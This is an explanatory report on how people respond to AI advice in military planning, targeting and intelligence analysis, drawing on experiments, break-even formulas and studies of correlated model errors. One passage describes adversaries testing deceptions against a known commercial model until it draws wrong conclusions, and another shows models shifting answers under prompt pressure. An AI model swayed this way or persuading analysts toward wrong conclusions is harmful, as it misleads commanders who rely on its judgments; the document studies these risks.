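Sorting requires separate accuracy figures for each kind of task. The model was more accurate than people overall, by 87.7% to 80.6%, so an organisation that knew only the averages would have given it every sentence. If an organisation gives people cases that the model handles better, the difference in the formula's brackets becomes negative and sorting lowers accuracy. Guessing which cases are hard for the model is risky because people tend to assume that the cases they find hard are also hard for the model.

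Measuring accuracy takes many cases with known answers. With 50 test cases, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is larger than the 10.8-point difference that made sorting worthwhile here. The organisation has to test its own people as well as the model, and test again when either changes. If the right answers become known only years later, or never, it cannot measure accuracy well enough to sort the work this way.

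## Experiments with military personnel and planners

Most of the civilian professionals described so far worked with a language-model assistant. But researchers have mostly given military personnel other aids, such as scripted advice about an aircraft, a replica of a targeting system, or software that matches weapons to targets. The researchers have not always measured whether the decisions were right.

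| Participants | Aid | Language model? | Correctness measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy | Scripted advice on whether an aircraft was friendly | No | Yes |
| 81 Australian trainee officers | Labels imitating image-recognition software | No | Yes |
| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Replica of a targeting system | Apparently not | No, only whether they approved strikes |
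| American, Canadian and British air force personnel | Planning software from several companies | Not disclosed | Yes, for people and software separately |

Armed forces have relied both too much and too little on automated systems in real operations. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* attributes them partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to operators' practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Researchers can't tell from such accidents how often people make either error, so they have run experiments.

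### Cadets identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take part in a short survey experiment, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, selected from an earlier nine-country experiment because they were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave a first answer in each round. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were also told whether the algorithm or analyst had been extensively tested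 or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

The main measure was how often participants switched answers. The researchers counted a switch to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias, but only in the five easier rounds, because in the harder rounds a feature was completely hidden and participants could not check the AI's advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
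|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice from any source | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper's headline rates of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for cadets understate the harm of wrong advice because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The adjusted rates, which cover only wrong advice, are about twice as high. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and from 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the adjusted rates probably include rounds in which the participant was wrong from the start and had no correct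 answer to give up, so they can't be converted directly into resistance rates.

The aversion figures are much less informative. They appear to cover nearly every round with AI advice, although the paper describes them as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds. The analysis includes 516. The AI would have been right in about 258 of these, and the researchers counted 229 cases of aversion. Cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right can't have wrongly rejected good advice that often. In many of the 229 cases, the cadet had probably answered correctly at first and had no reason to switch because the AI agreed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cadets were as averse to AI as the public, or that aversion was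 more common than automation bias in either group.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Neither factor significantly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but it could not have made them more accurate, because the advice was equally likely to be right however the adviser was described.

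### Why the comparison cannot isolate training

Cadets at West Point learn about AI and about making decisions in war, which Kahn and colleagues suggest may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove this, because the two groups differed in many other ways and military training wasn't randomly assigned.

The difference in skill is especially important because the public scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Many of these participants may have had no idea which aircraft was which, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's. Cadets may have resisted wrong advice simply because they could see that it was wrong.

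The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Someone who would get 77% right over hundreds of rounds could easily get three or all five right, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after many more people had used AI tools and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI had not changed enough to matter. The cadets were also all at an American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Cadets were more likely to be men and to study science or engineering, and they knew more about AI.

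Training could most obviously have helped by teaching people about AI, but the evidence that such knowledge helps is mixed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports the earlier experiment, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. In the comparison with cadets, however, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. That analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise that levels off.

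To measure the effect of training, researchers could randomly assign some cadets to take an AI course a term earlier than others, and test both groups after the first group finishes the course and before the second starts. They would also need to test serving analysts, because cadets have had little time to gain experience. Among civilian experts, experience protected against the assistant's errors mainly when the experts could check the evidence directly and the error was obvious.

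### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment found no sign that wrong advice misled trainee officers or that right advice helped them. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainees in August and September 2024 and reported the results in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. Each clip showed a stranger carrying either a gun or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. The trainee could click to shoot or let the clip finish.

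The right decision depended on the laws of war and on the trainees' orders, which allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels, like those that image-recognition software produces, which identified objects either correctly or incorrectly.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. In the first set of clips, what the stranger carried had a large effect. If the researchers used a standard logistic model, as is usual in this kind of experiment, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29% when he had a camera. At that rate, trainees would have shot many people who were holding cameras, so correct labels could have prevented many mistakes.

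The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. For a decision that trainees got right half the time, the estimate for correct labels in those clips has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points.

Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and they suggest this warning may have led the trainees to ignore the labels. In the consulting experiment, a similar warning did not stop people from following GPT-4. But the trainees could look at the object themselves, while the consultants had to find the decisive evidence in a file of interviews. GPT-4 also gave the consultants reasons for its answer, whereas the trainees saw only a label. The Australian result is therefore a poor guide to how officers would respond to an assistant that gives reasons for its answers.

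### Approving a strike is not the same as being right

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest of these experiments with serving personnel. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested its effect on the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

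Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

These results show which source of intelligence people were more willing to act on, but not whether it led to better decisions. In the invented example below, officers consider 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 would hit the wrong target. They approve 85 when they think the intelligence came from people and 75 when they think it came from an AI.

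| Supposed source of the intelligence | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 70 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 85 |
| AI, if officers reject more sound strikes | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| AI, if officers reject more mistaken strikes | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 75 |

The approval rate falls by 10 points in both AI rows, but distrust of the AI prevents ten sound strikes and no mistaken ones in the first row, while in the second it prevents ten mistaken strikes without preventing any sound ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need scenarios in which they knew whether each target had been correctly identified. Even then, an officer might rightly refuse to strike a correctly identified target because too many civilians would die.

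The Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence, but that counts as algorithm aversion only if the AI's intelligence was at least as reliable.

For the same reason, closing the gap with more detail did not necessarily improve decisions. The detail may have helped people recognise sound recommendations, or it may have made them more willing to approve any recommendation. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, physicians accepted CORA's answers more often when a citation seemed to support them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

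Shereshevsky also reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out the three researchers' plans to test whether people defer more to intelligence from an AI than from human analysts. This comparison can show whether people trust the AI more than they trust colleagues, but not whether they check either carefully enough. For example, officers who approved 95% of human recommendations and 90% of AI recommendations would appear averse to AI even if a third of each were wrong.

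Lower approval of each strike also does not necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky warns that AI could greatly increase the number of available targets, though he says this argument is theoretical, not experimental. In his illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if officers approved AI targets only half as often, they would still approve far more AI targets than human-found ones.

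### Subtle errors in Air Force plans

The US Air Force has tested software on planning tasks that military staff do in their jobs. In a series of events called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Three of these events took place in 2025.

In DASH-2, held in July, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all of the software's plans were viable and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show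 Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A battle manager would have to know both the weapon and the weather to notice the error.

The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It says that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible if people's plans also contained many errors.

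Software that is only as accurate as people can still give them more to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of every 300 would be unusable. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a battle manager would not have to read them all. The battle manager would most need to know how often the top-ranked suggestions are right, which can't be determined from an average over all of them.

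The final demonstrations compared battle managers with and without the software, and the Air Force measured the quality of their work, but Henley reports no accuracy figure for the assisted crews. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the software often included explanations with its rankings, which gave battle managers more confidence. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations also made people more confident but did not help them spot wrong answers, so the battle managers' confidence may not have been justified.

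### The 97% and the 48%

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The task was to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan to attack a target, move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the plans from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those made by people. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

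The comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best of seven teams' tools, at 97%, against people in general, at 48%. The best of several scores is partly luck. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time, and judges assessed 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93%. Luck of this kind can't explain a 49-point gap, but it could make the best tool look better than it was.

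Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, but some problems involved ships, space systems or electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training. Participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

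Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of background, including spreadsheets on weapons' performance. The company with the best tool had put all of this into a form its software could use. People had to remember it under pressure, and often forgot or misremembered details. As in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, the software's score partly reflects the work people did to prepare the information.

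DASH-3 also didn't fully test the kind of mistake Claude had described after DASH-2. The simulation couldn't properly include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A 97% score in that setting doesn't show that the software had learned to account for cloud when choosing a weapon.

The 97% figure is not evidence about language models in particular, because it isn't publicly known what kind of AI produced it. The Air Force did not name the companies, and Henley mentions language models only as a possible source of hallucinations, which the organisers said they did not observe. Some of the tools may have used a language model to read instructions or explain a plan, while others may have relied on conventional programs that search through combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes.

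It also does not measure how well people plan with the software's help. In Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, physicians gained little from using a model that far outscored them. Planners might do better, since they would see a complete plan without having to ask the right questions. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The published results include no test of whether people who start from such a plan correct its mistakes, miss them or add new ones.

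The task in DASH-3 also differed from intelligence analysis because planners could take the figures on weapons and targets as given, while an analyst often has to decide whether a report is true. Later work has continued to focus on planning and speed. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a follow-up called MASH, which tested whether tools from the first three DASH events could work together.

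### Intelligence analysts

Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial in which working intelligence analysts used a language-model assistant. The closest studies are small or preliminary. A 2026 pilot with the Brazilian Air Force involved four image analysts, so one unusually quick or careful person could have changed the average. *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (2025), a paper about using AI to combine satellite images, documents and other data, describes its uplift study as preliminary.

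## What an unseen frontier means for military analysts

Without such a trial, an agency deciding whether to give its analysts an assistant has to reason from studies of other professions. Those studies cannot predict how analysts would perform, but they show that the decision depends on how analysts respond to advice and how often the model is right when it disagrees with them. An agency could measure the first, but the second would be much harder to learn.

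### When an assistant helps

Suppose an analyst judges a set of cases alone and then sees a model's answers. The cases that matter are those where exactly one of the two is right. Call the share of those cases in which the model is right q, her adoption rate a and her resistance rate r. She corrects an error in q × a of these cases and makes a new one in (1 − q) × (1 − r) of them. The assistant therefore makes her more accurate if

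q × a > (1 − q) × (1 − r)

Solving for q gives the break-even point:

break-even q = (1 − r) ÷ (a + 1 − r)

In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians had an adoption rate of 0.643 and a resistance rate of 0.646, which puts the break-even point at about 0.36. At those rates, an assistant that was wrong in six out of ten of these disagreements would still help. The break-even point is low because the physicians accepted right advice more often than wrong advice. An analyst who accepted both equally often would break even at 0.5, however much advice she accepted.

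That calculation counts every error equally. In practice, an assistant might correct many small mistakes about the size of enemy units and occasionally persuade an analyst to withdraw a correct warning of an attack. If a new error costs c times as much as a corrected one saves, the break-even point rises:

break-even q = c × (1 − r) ÷ (a + c × (1 − r))

The table applies both formulas to the dermatology trial. The fivefold cost is an invented figure.

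| Disagreements in the trial | Actual q | Break-even q, equal costs | Break-even q, new errors cost five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| No citation seemed supportive | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

CORA was right often enough to help in every row, but only barely when a citation seemed to support its answer and a new error counts five times as much as a corrected one. The formulas also leave out the six cases in which physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. With those included, physicians corrected 110 errors and made 23 new ones, so the harm would slightly outweigh the benefit at the fivefold weighting.

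These rates come from physicians answering multiple-choice questions and are only an illustration. Analysts' rates could be higher or lower. Even for physicians, the rates are rough. Given the confidence interval for the resistance rate alone, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.43 with equal costs, or from 0.63 to 0.79 with the fivefold cost.

If the model alone is more accurate than the analyst alone, q is above 0.5. But comparing their overall accuracy is no substitute for measuring q on each kind of question, because an average can hide a kind on which the model is usually the one that is wrong. Suppose that in 100 disagreements where one side is right, 80 concern the identity of military equipment and the model is right in 72 of them. The other 20 concern an opponent's intentions, and the model is right in only 4. Overall q is 0.76, which looks safe. At the physicians'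 rates, the assistant would correct about 46 errors about equipment and cause 3, but on intentions it would correct fewer than 3 and cause nearly 6.

If analysts knew where this frontier lay, they would use the assistant for questions about equipment and ignore it on questions about intentions. An agency that knows only how the assistant performs on average would recommend it for both.

### Why q is hard to learn in intelligence work

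Chanda and colleagues had an answer key, but an analyst who judges whether a government intends to invade its neighbour may wait months to learn whether she was right, and may never find out. If her warning leads the neighbour to mobilise and the government then calls off the attack, her correct judgment will look like a false alarm.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, reports that Sherman Kent, who helped establish analysis at the CIA, thought it "almost impossible" to say how accurate intelligence estimates were. It lists the usual reasons, including that an estimate that an event is 70% likely is never simply right or wrong, and that every question is unique. It also cites Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that agencies can partly overcome these problems. An agency can collect a hundred 70% estimates and count how many of the events happened.

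A model may have read about past events in training, so they may be a flawed test even though their known outcomes seem to make testing easier. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes this leakage as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting. It also cites research showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know what happened does not reliably make it answer as if it didn't know.

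Leakage can greatly inflate a model's apparent accuracy. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had answers. He suspected leakage in 27% of them, because all three models were extremely confident and right. He scored forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.183 on all the questions but 0.242 without the suspect ones, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Some of the suspect questions may have been easy, since the human forecasters' score also worsened without them, from 0.084 to 0.100. But an agency that tested GPT-4o on the full set could have greatly overestimated its ability to forecast future events.

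Classified material creates another gap between tests and real work. A model's developers cannot test it on secret intercepts, and its accuracy on newspaper articles may not carry over to fragments of coded conversation. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing ask how to verify that a model's summaries meet professional standards, given that a model can invent its sources and give different answers to identical requests. They present this as an open research question and report no results.

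Unlike doctors diagnosing a disease, military analysts also face opponents who try to deceive them. An army can park dummy tanks where satellites will see them or broadcast false orders by radio. If it knows which commercial model an agency uses, it could test a deception on the same model beforehand and adjust the deception until the model draws the wrong conclusion. A model's record against opponents who were not trying to fool it would then be a poor guide to q.

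The wording of a question can also affect a model's conclusions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen frontier models on artificial data with known answers. The models that were most accurate on neutral questions were often the ones that changed their conclusions most when pressed towards a particular answer. An agency that chose its model by its score on neutral questions might therefore choose one that is unusually easy to sway. An analyst whose superiors expect a certain finding may convey that expectation in her prompt. The tests concerned data analysis, so the size of the effect on intelligence questions is unknown.

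Even a well-measured q goes out of date when events change the mix of tasks. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 disagreements were about equipment. Suppose a crisis begins and 60 of the next 100 are about intentions. The model is no worse at either kind of question, but q falls from 0.76 to 0.48. That is still above the break-even point of 0.36 for equally harmful errors, but far below the 0.73 needed if new errors are five times as harmful. Errors are also likely to do more harm in a crisis than in a quiet month.

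Air-defence software performs a narrower task, so its reliability is easier to measure. It classifies radar tracks, for instance as friendly aircraft or hostile missiles. Engineers can fly aircraft of known types past the radar or replay recorded tracks, and count the mistakes for each type. They know the right answer each time and can repeat the test thousands of times, whereas nobody can repeat a government's decision to go to war. Testing does not guarantee safety, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed, and combat can produce tracks that the tests did not include.

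Research on AI for intelligence does little to fill the gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of work with publicly available information, found no paper that tested whether AI-assisted intelligence led to faster, more accurate or better-calibrated decisions. In one study it covers, models could produce structured drafts of reports on cyber threats, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept when the task was to work out who was behind a complex attack.

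The civilian experiments are therefore still the best evidence on how analysts might respond to a wrong answer. Consultants, physicians and students have all given up correct judgments for plausible wrong ones, and analysts probably sometimes do too, though their training in questioning sources may protect them somewhat. The general pattern is much more likely to carry over to analysts than the particular rates are, and a q measured in dermatology cannot be used to estimate q for judgments about an opponent's intentions.

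### When analysts share a model

Agencies often ask several analysts to examine an important question so that one can catch another's mistake. This works less well if they all consult the same model. Suppose three analysts have each reached the right answer, and the model then gives all three the same wrong one. If each independently resists the wrong answer as often as the physicians did overall, a majority will end up wrong 29% of the time, only slightly less often than a single analyst would (35%).

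When a citation seems to support the wrong answer, a majority vote of three analysts is more likely to be wrong than a single analyst. The physicians' resistance rate in that case was 34.8%. At that rate, a single analyst would be wrong 65% of the time and a majority of three 72% of the time. Majority voting helps only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

A commander who gets the same conclusion from two agencies may reasonably treat the second report as confirmation. If analysts at both agencies took the conclusion from the same model, the second report adds little evidence, and the commander may not realise that the two reports share a source of error.

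Using models from different companies may help with this, but how much depends on how independent the models' errors are. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that combining advice improves accuracy because independent errors tend to cancel out. The CIA plans to buy from several vendors, although its stated reason is to avoid depending on one company's terms, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

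Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from hundreds of models to measure how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. An agency that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

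Spiro found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If several sources make errors of similar size with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average, compared with that of one source, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ number of sources)

Averaging three sources with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 32%.

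Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this exaggerates how unusual the models are. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions. Two excellent forecasters who both call an event 70% likely will also be wrong together if it doesn't happen, without sharing any bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how much excess agreement researchers find depends on what they assume about the difficulty of the questions. This objection applies less to Kim and colleagues' result, because they looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Even on those questions, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low standard of comparison.

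Asking the same model again does not remove the errors it shares with other models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around its own average, so averaging them would remove the scatter. But the averages were also wrong, and different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65. Thirty similar answers from one model may therefore look like strong evidence even if they all contain the same mistake.

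It is less clear whether people absorb these shared errors. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He found no sign that the community's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers more than movement towards the truth would explain. But he allowed only about three months for people to adopt the tool, and by his own calculation he had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. The forecasters were also skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than the models'.

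AI help can even make people's mistakes less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had help from a predictive AI system on the first 15 of 30 cases became more accurate and made fewer errors in common. Their collective answers were right 93.2% of the time, close to the 95.8% expected if their errors had been fully independent. For people without AI, the figures were 82.1% and 87.4%. Individuals in another group, who had AI help on a different schedule, also improved, but their collective answers fell slightly further short of the benchmark for independent errors than those of people without AI. The risk of sharing a model therefore depends on how people use it. An agency could reduce the risk by having at least one analyst reach a conclusion before seeing the model's.

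### Why review may miss a well-argued mistake

Review is supposed to catch errors before a report reaches a commander. The main rules for American intelligence agencies are in *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. Its nine standards of analytic tradecraft include describing how credible the sources are, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternative explanations and arguing clearly and logically. A reviewer can look for all of these in the text of a report.

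Accuracy is also among the nine, but a reviewer usually can't judge it at the time. According to the directive, clear wording makes it possible to assess accuracy "when all necessary information is available", which may be long after the commander has acted. Until then, the reviewer has to rely mainly on the quality of the reasoning.

This makes sense if good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Marcoci and colleagues identify that as one of three assumptions behind the directive and left it for a later study. They tested the other two, that reviewers can apply the standards consistently and that the standards capture good reasoning. Postgraduate students used a simplified version of the official rating scale to mark reports on invented problems. Basic training made their marks more consistent and closer to those of experienced evaluators. But the problems came with all the information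 needed to solve them, unlike most intelligence questions. Marcoci and colleagues also quote Tetlock and Mellers, who say that the agencies have placed "a massive institutional bet" on the link between following such standards and being right.

Language models make it riskier to judge an argument by how well it is written. When a person had to write every sentence, a clear and well-organised argument was some evidence that they had thought the problem through. A model can write a clear and well-organised argument for the wrong conclusion, as GPT-4 did in the brand case.

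ICD 203 covers more than the quality of the prose, and some of its standards should expose a model's mistakes. A reviewer who opens the cited sources may find that one does not exist. It is harder to notice when a summary has turned an observation into an interpretation. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, imagines a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. A model might write that he drove evasively. That summary reads well and cites a real report, but the man could have been lost or drunk. McMahon says a tool should report what the team saw, label any interpretation separately and cite the basis for it.

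McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote the paper while at Harvard, cites the consulting experiment as a warning to intelligence agencies. He points out that ICD 203 does not explicitly discuss technology. The agencies' directive on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, does not fill this gap, because it refers questions of analytic bias back to ICD 203. McMahon proposes a new clause that would require analysts to rely on their independent judgment when they use generative AI, and to be able to explain their reasoning and evidence.

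The clause would make clear who is responsible for a report, but it might not prevent many errors. If a model has persuaded an analyst, she can explain her judgment by repeating the model's reasoning, and she may sincerely believe the judgment is her own.

Debora Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), a research note in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, raises similar concerns. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University but writes in a personal capacity, warns that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. She also thinks they may draw analysts towards the most common interpretation of events and reduce the discussions with mentors in which junior analysts learn to think. She presents no new data.

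Pfaff recommends that analysts disclose their prompts and what the AI contributed, receive training in its limits, and use several models alongside human judgment. She also wants agencies to audit the role of AI in mistaken assessments, and to protect dissent through devil's advocacy and other structured techniques. With disclosure, a commander would at least know when two agreeing reports relied on the same model. But there is little evidence for structured techniques. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of the 12 techniques in an American primer for analysts. The review found credible research on only three of them and consistent experimental support for one.

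CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would not do analysts' thinking for them. But he also said they would "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, according to Defense One. Key judgments are the conclusions readers look at first. An analyst who starts from an AI-drafted conclusion is in much the same position as a physician who sees a model's diagnosis before forming her own.

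An AI reviewer may also miss an error that it shares with the AI that wrote the draft. Kim and colleagues had some models judge others' answers, using each judge's own answers as the key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. The effect was stronger when the judge and the judged model came from the same company. An AI reviewer could still usefully check whether every claim has a source or whether a draft discusses alternatives, but its approval is weak evidence that the main conclusion is right.

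### The case for using an assistant anyway

Unaided analysts also make serious mistakes, so an agency is not necessarily safer without an assistant. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Scholars disagree about how to divide the blame between analysts and political leaders, but Marcoci and colleagues note that even a leading critic of the later reforms accepts that there is much room for analytical error.

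Withholding good advice also does harm. At CORA's q and the physicians' rates, for every 100 disagreements where one side was right, an assistant would correct about 50 errors and cause about 8. An agency that banned the assistant to prevent the 8 would leave the 50 uncorrected. It might never notice them, because investigators can find that an analyst followed bad advice but will rarely ask what advice she could have had.

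Delay can also do harm, and ICD 203 requires analysis to arrive in time to be acted on. Suppose a commander has to decide tonight whether to move troops out of range of a possible missile attack. An assisted assessment that is right 70% of the time may save lives if it arrives tonight, whereas an unaided one that is right 80% of the time would be useless to her tomorrow. Analysts can also use some of the time they save to check the answers that matter most.

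Shereshevsky thinks legal and ethical writers have been too quick to assume that soldiers will defer to machines. He warns that this claim could become conventional wisdom through repetition before anyone knows whether it is true. He also says that military AI could help people distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, in which case someone who rejected its advice might kill civilians. In his experiment on strike approvals, described earlier, participants were reluctant to act on AI intelligence. We don't know whether that reluctance improved their decisions, but it is a good reason not to assume that analysts' resistance rates would be low.

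The case for an assistant is strongest where analysts can check its work quickly. Pfaff herself accepts that AI suits translation and searching large collections for relevant documents. If a model finds a forgotten report, the analyst can open it and see whether it matters. The analyst has no comparable way to check a model's judgment of what a foreign leader will do next.

On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike has entered this debate but cannot settle it, because nobody has publicly established what part AI played. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found two main failures: staff missed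 a note from an analyst, and systems did not share information. However, Bloomberg reported that the AI-enabled targeting system Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, the Associated Press (2026) found no final official account of the attack, and in late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. The missed note could support either side, since a good search tool might have found it, but a confident AI recommendation might have made people less likely to look.

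### What agencies could measure

Agencies can measure some of what they need before they know how events turn out. They could begin by having analysts record a judgment, with a probability, before seeing the model's. Agencies could then count how often analysts disagree with the model and how often they change their own judgment after seeing the model's.

How often analysts switch to the model's answer is informative even when nobody knows who was right. In the dermatology trial, physicians switched in roughly 58% of the cases where either they or CORA was right, but not both. If analysts switched in nearly every disagreement, their adoption rate would be close to 1 and their resistance rate close to 0, so they would add almost nothing to the model. The break-even q would then be 0.5 if giving up a right answer were as bad as keeping a wrong one, or 0.83 if it were five times as bad. Analysts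 who almost never switched would get little from the assistant, however good it was.

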